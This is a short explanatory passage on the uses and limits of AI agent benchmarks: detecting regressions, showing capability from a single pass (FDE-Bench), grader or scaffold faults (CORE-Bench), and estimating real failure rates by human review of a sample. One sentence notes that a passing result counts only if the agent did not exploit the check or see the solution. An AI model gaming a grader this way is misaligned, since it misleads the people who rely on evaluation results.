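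Benchmarks are also good at detecting regressions, which are abilities that an update has damaged. Suppose the airline's agent cancelled booking 17 correctly in all ten trials last week and fails all ten after a change to its tools. The snapshot, instruction and grader are the same, so the change is probably the cause, and the transcripts may show that a tool now expects the booking number in a different form. The benchmark can detect this regression even if real customers don't talk like the simulated one. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the update did no damage, since it may have affected something that no task covers.

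Finally, a single pass can show that an agent is able to do a task. For example, one successful replay in FDE-Bench shows that an agent can deploy a working application from a description, provided that the agent didn't exploit the check and hadn't seen the solution. Failures don't prove that an agent can't do the task, because the grader or the scaffold may be at fault, as with Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench.

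None of these uses gives a company its own failure rate. To estimate that, the company can let the agent handle a limited number of real requests and have people review a random sample. If they find ten failures among 200 reviewed requests, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Because the requests, customers and systems are real, the estimate doesn't depend on how well a benchmark imitates them. Reviewers can still make mistakes, and the company has to repeat the review when the agent or the work changes.
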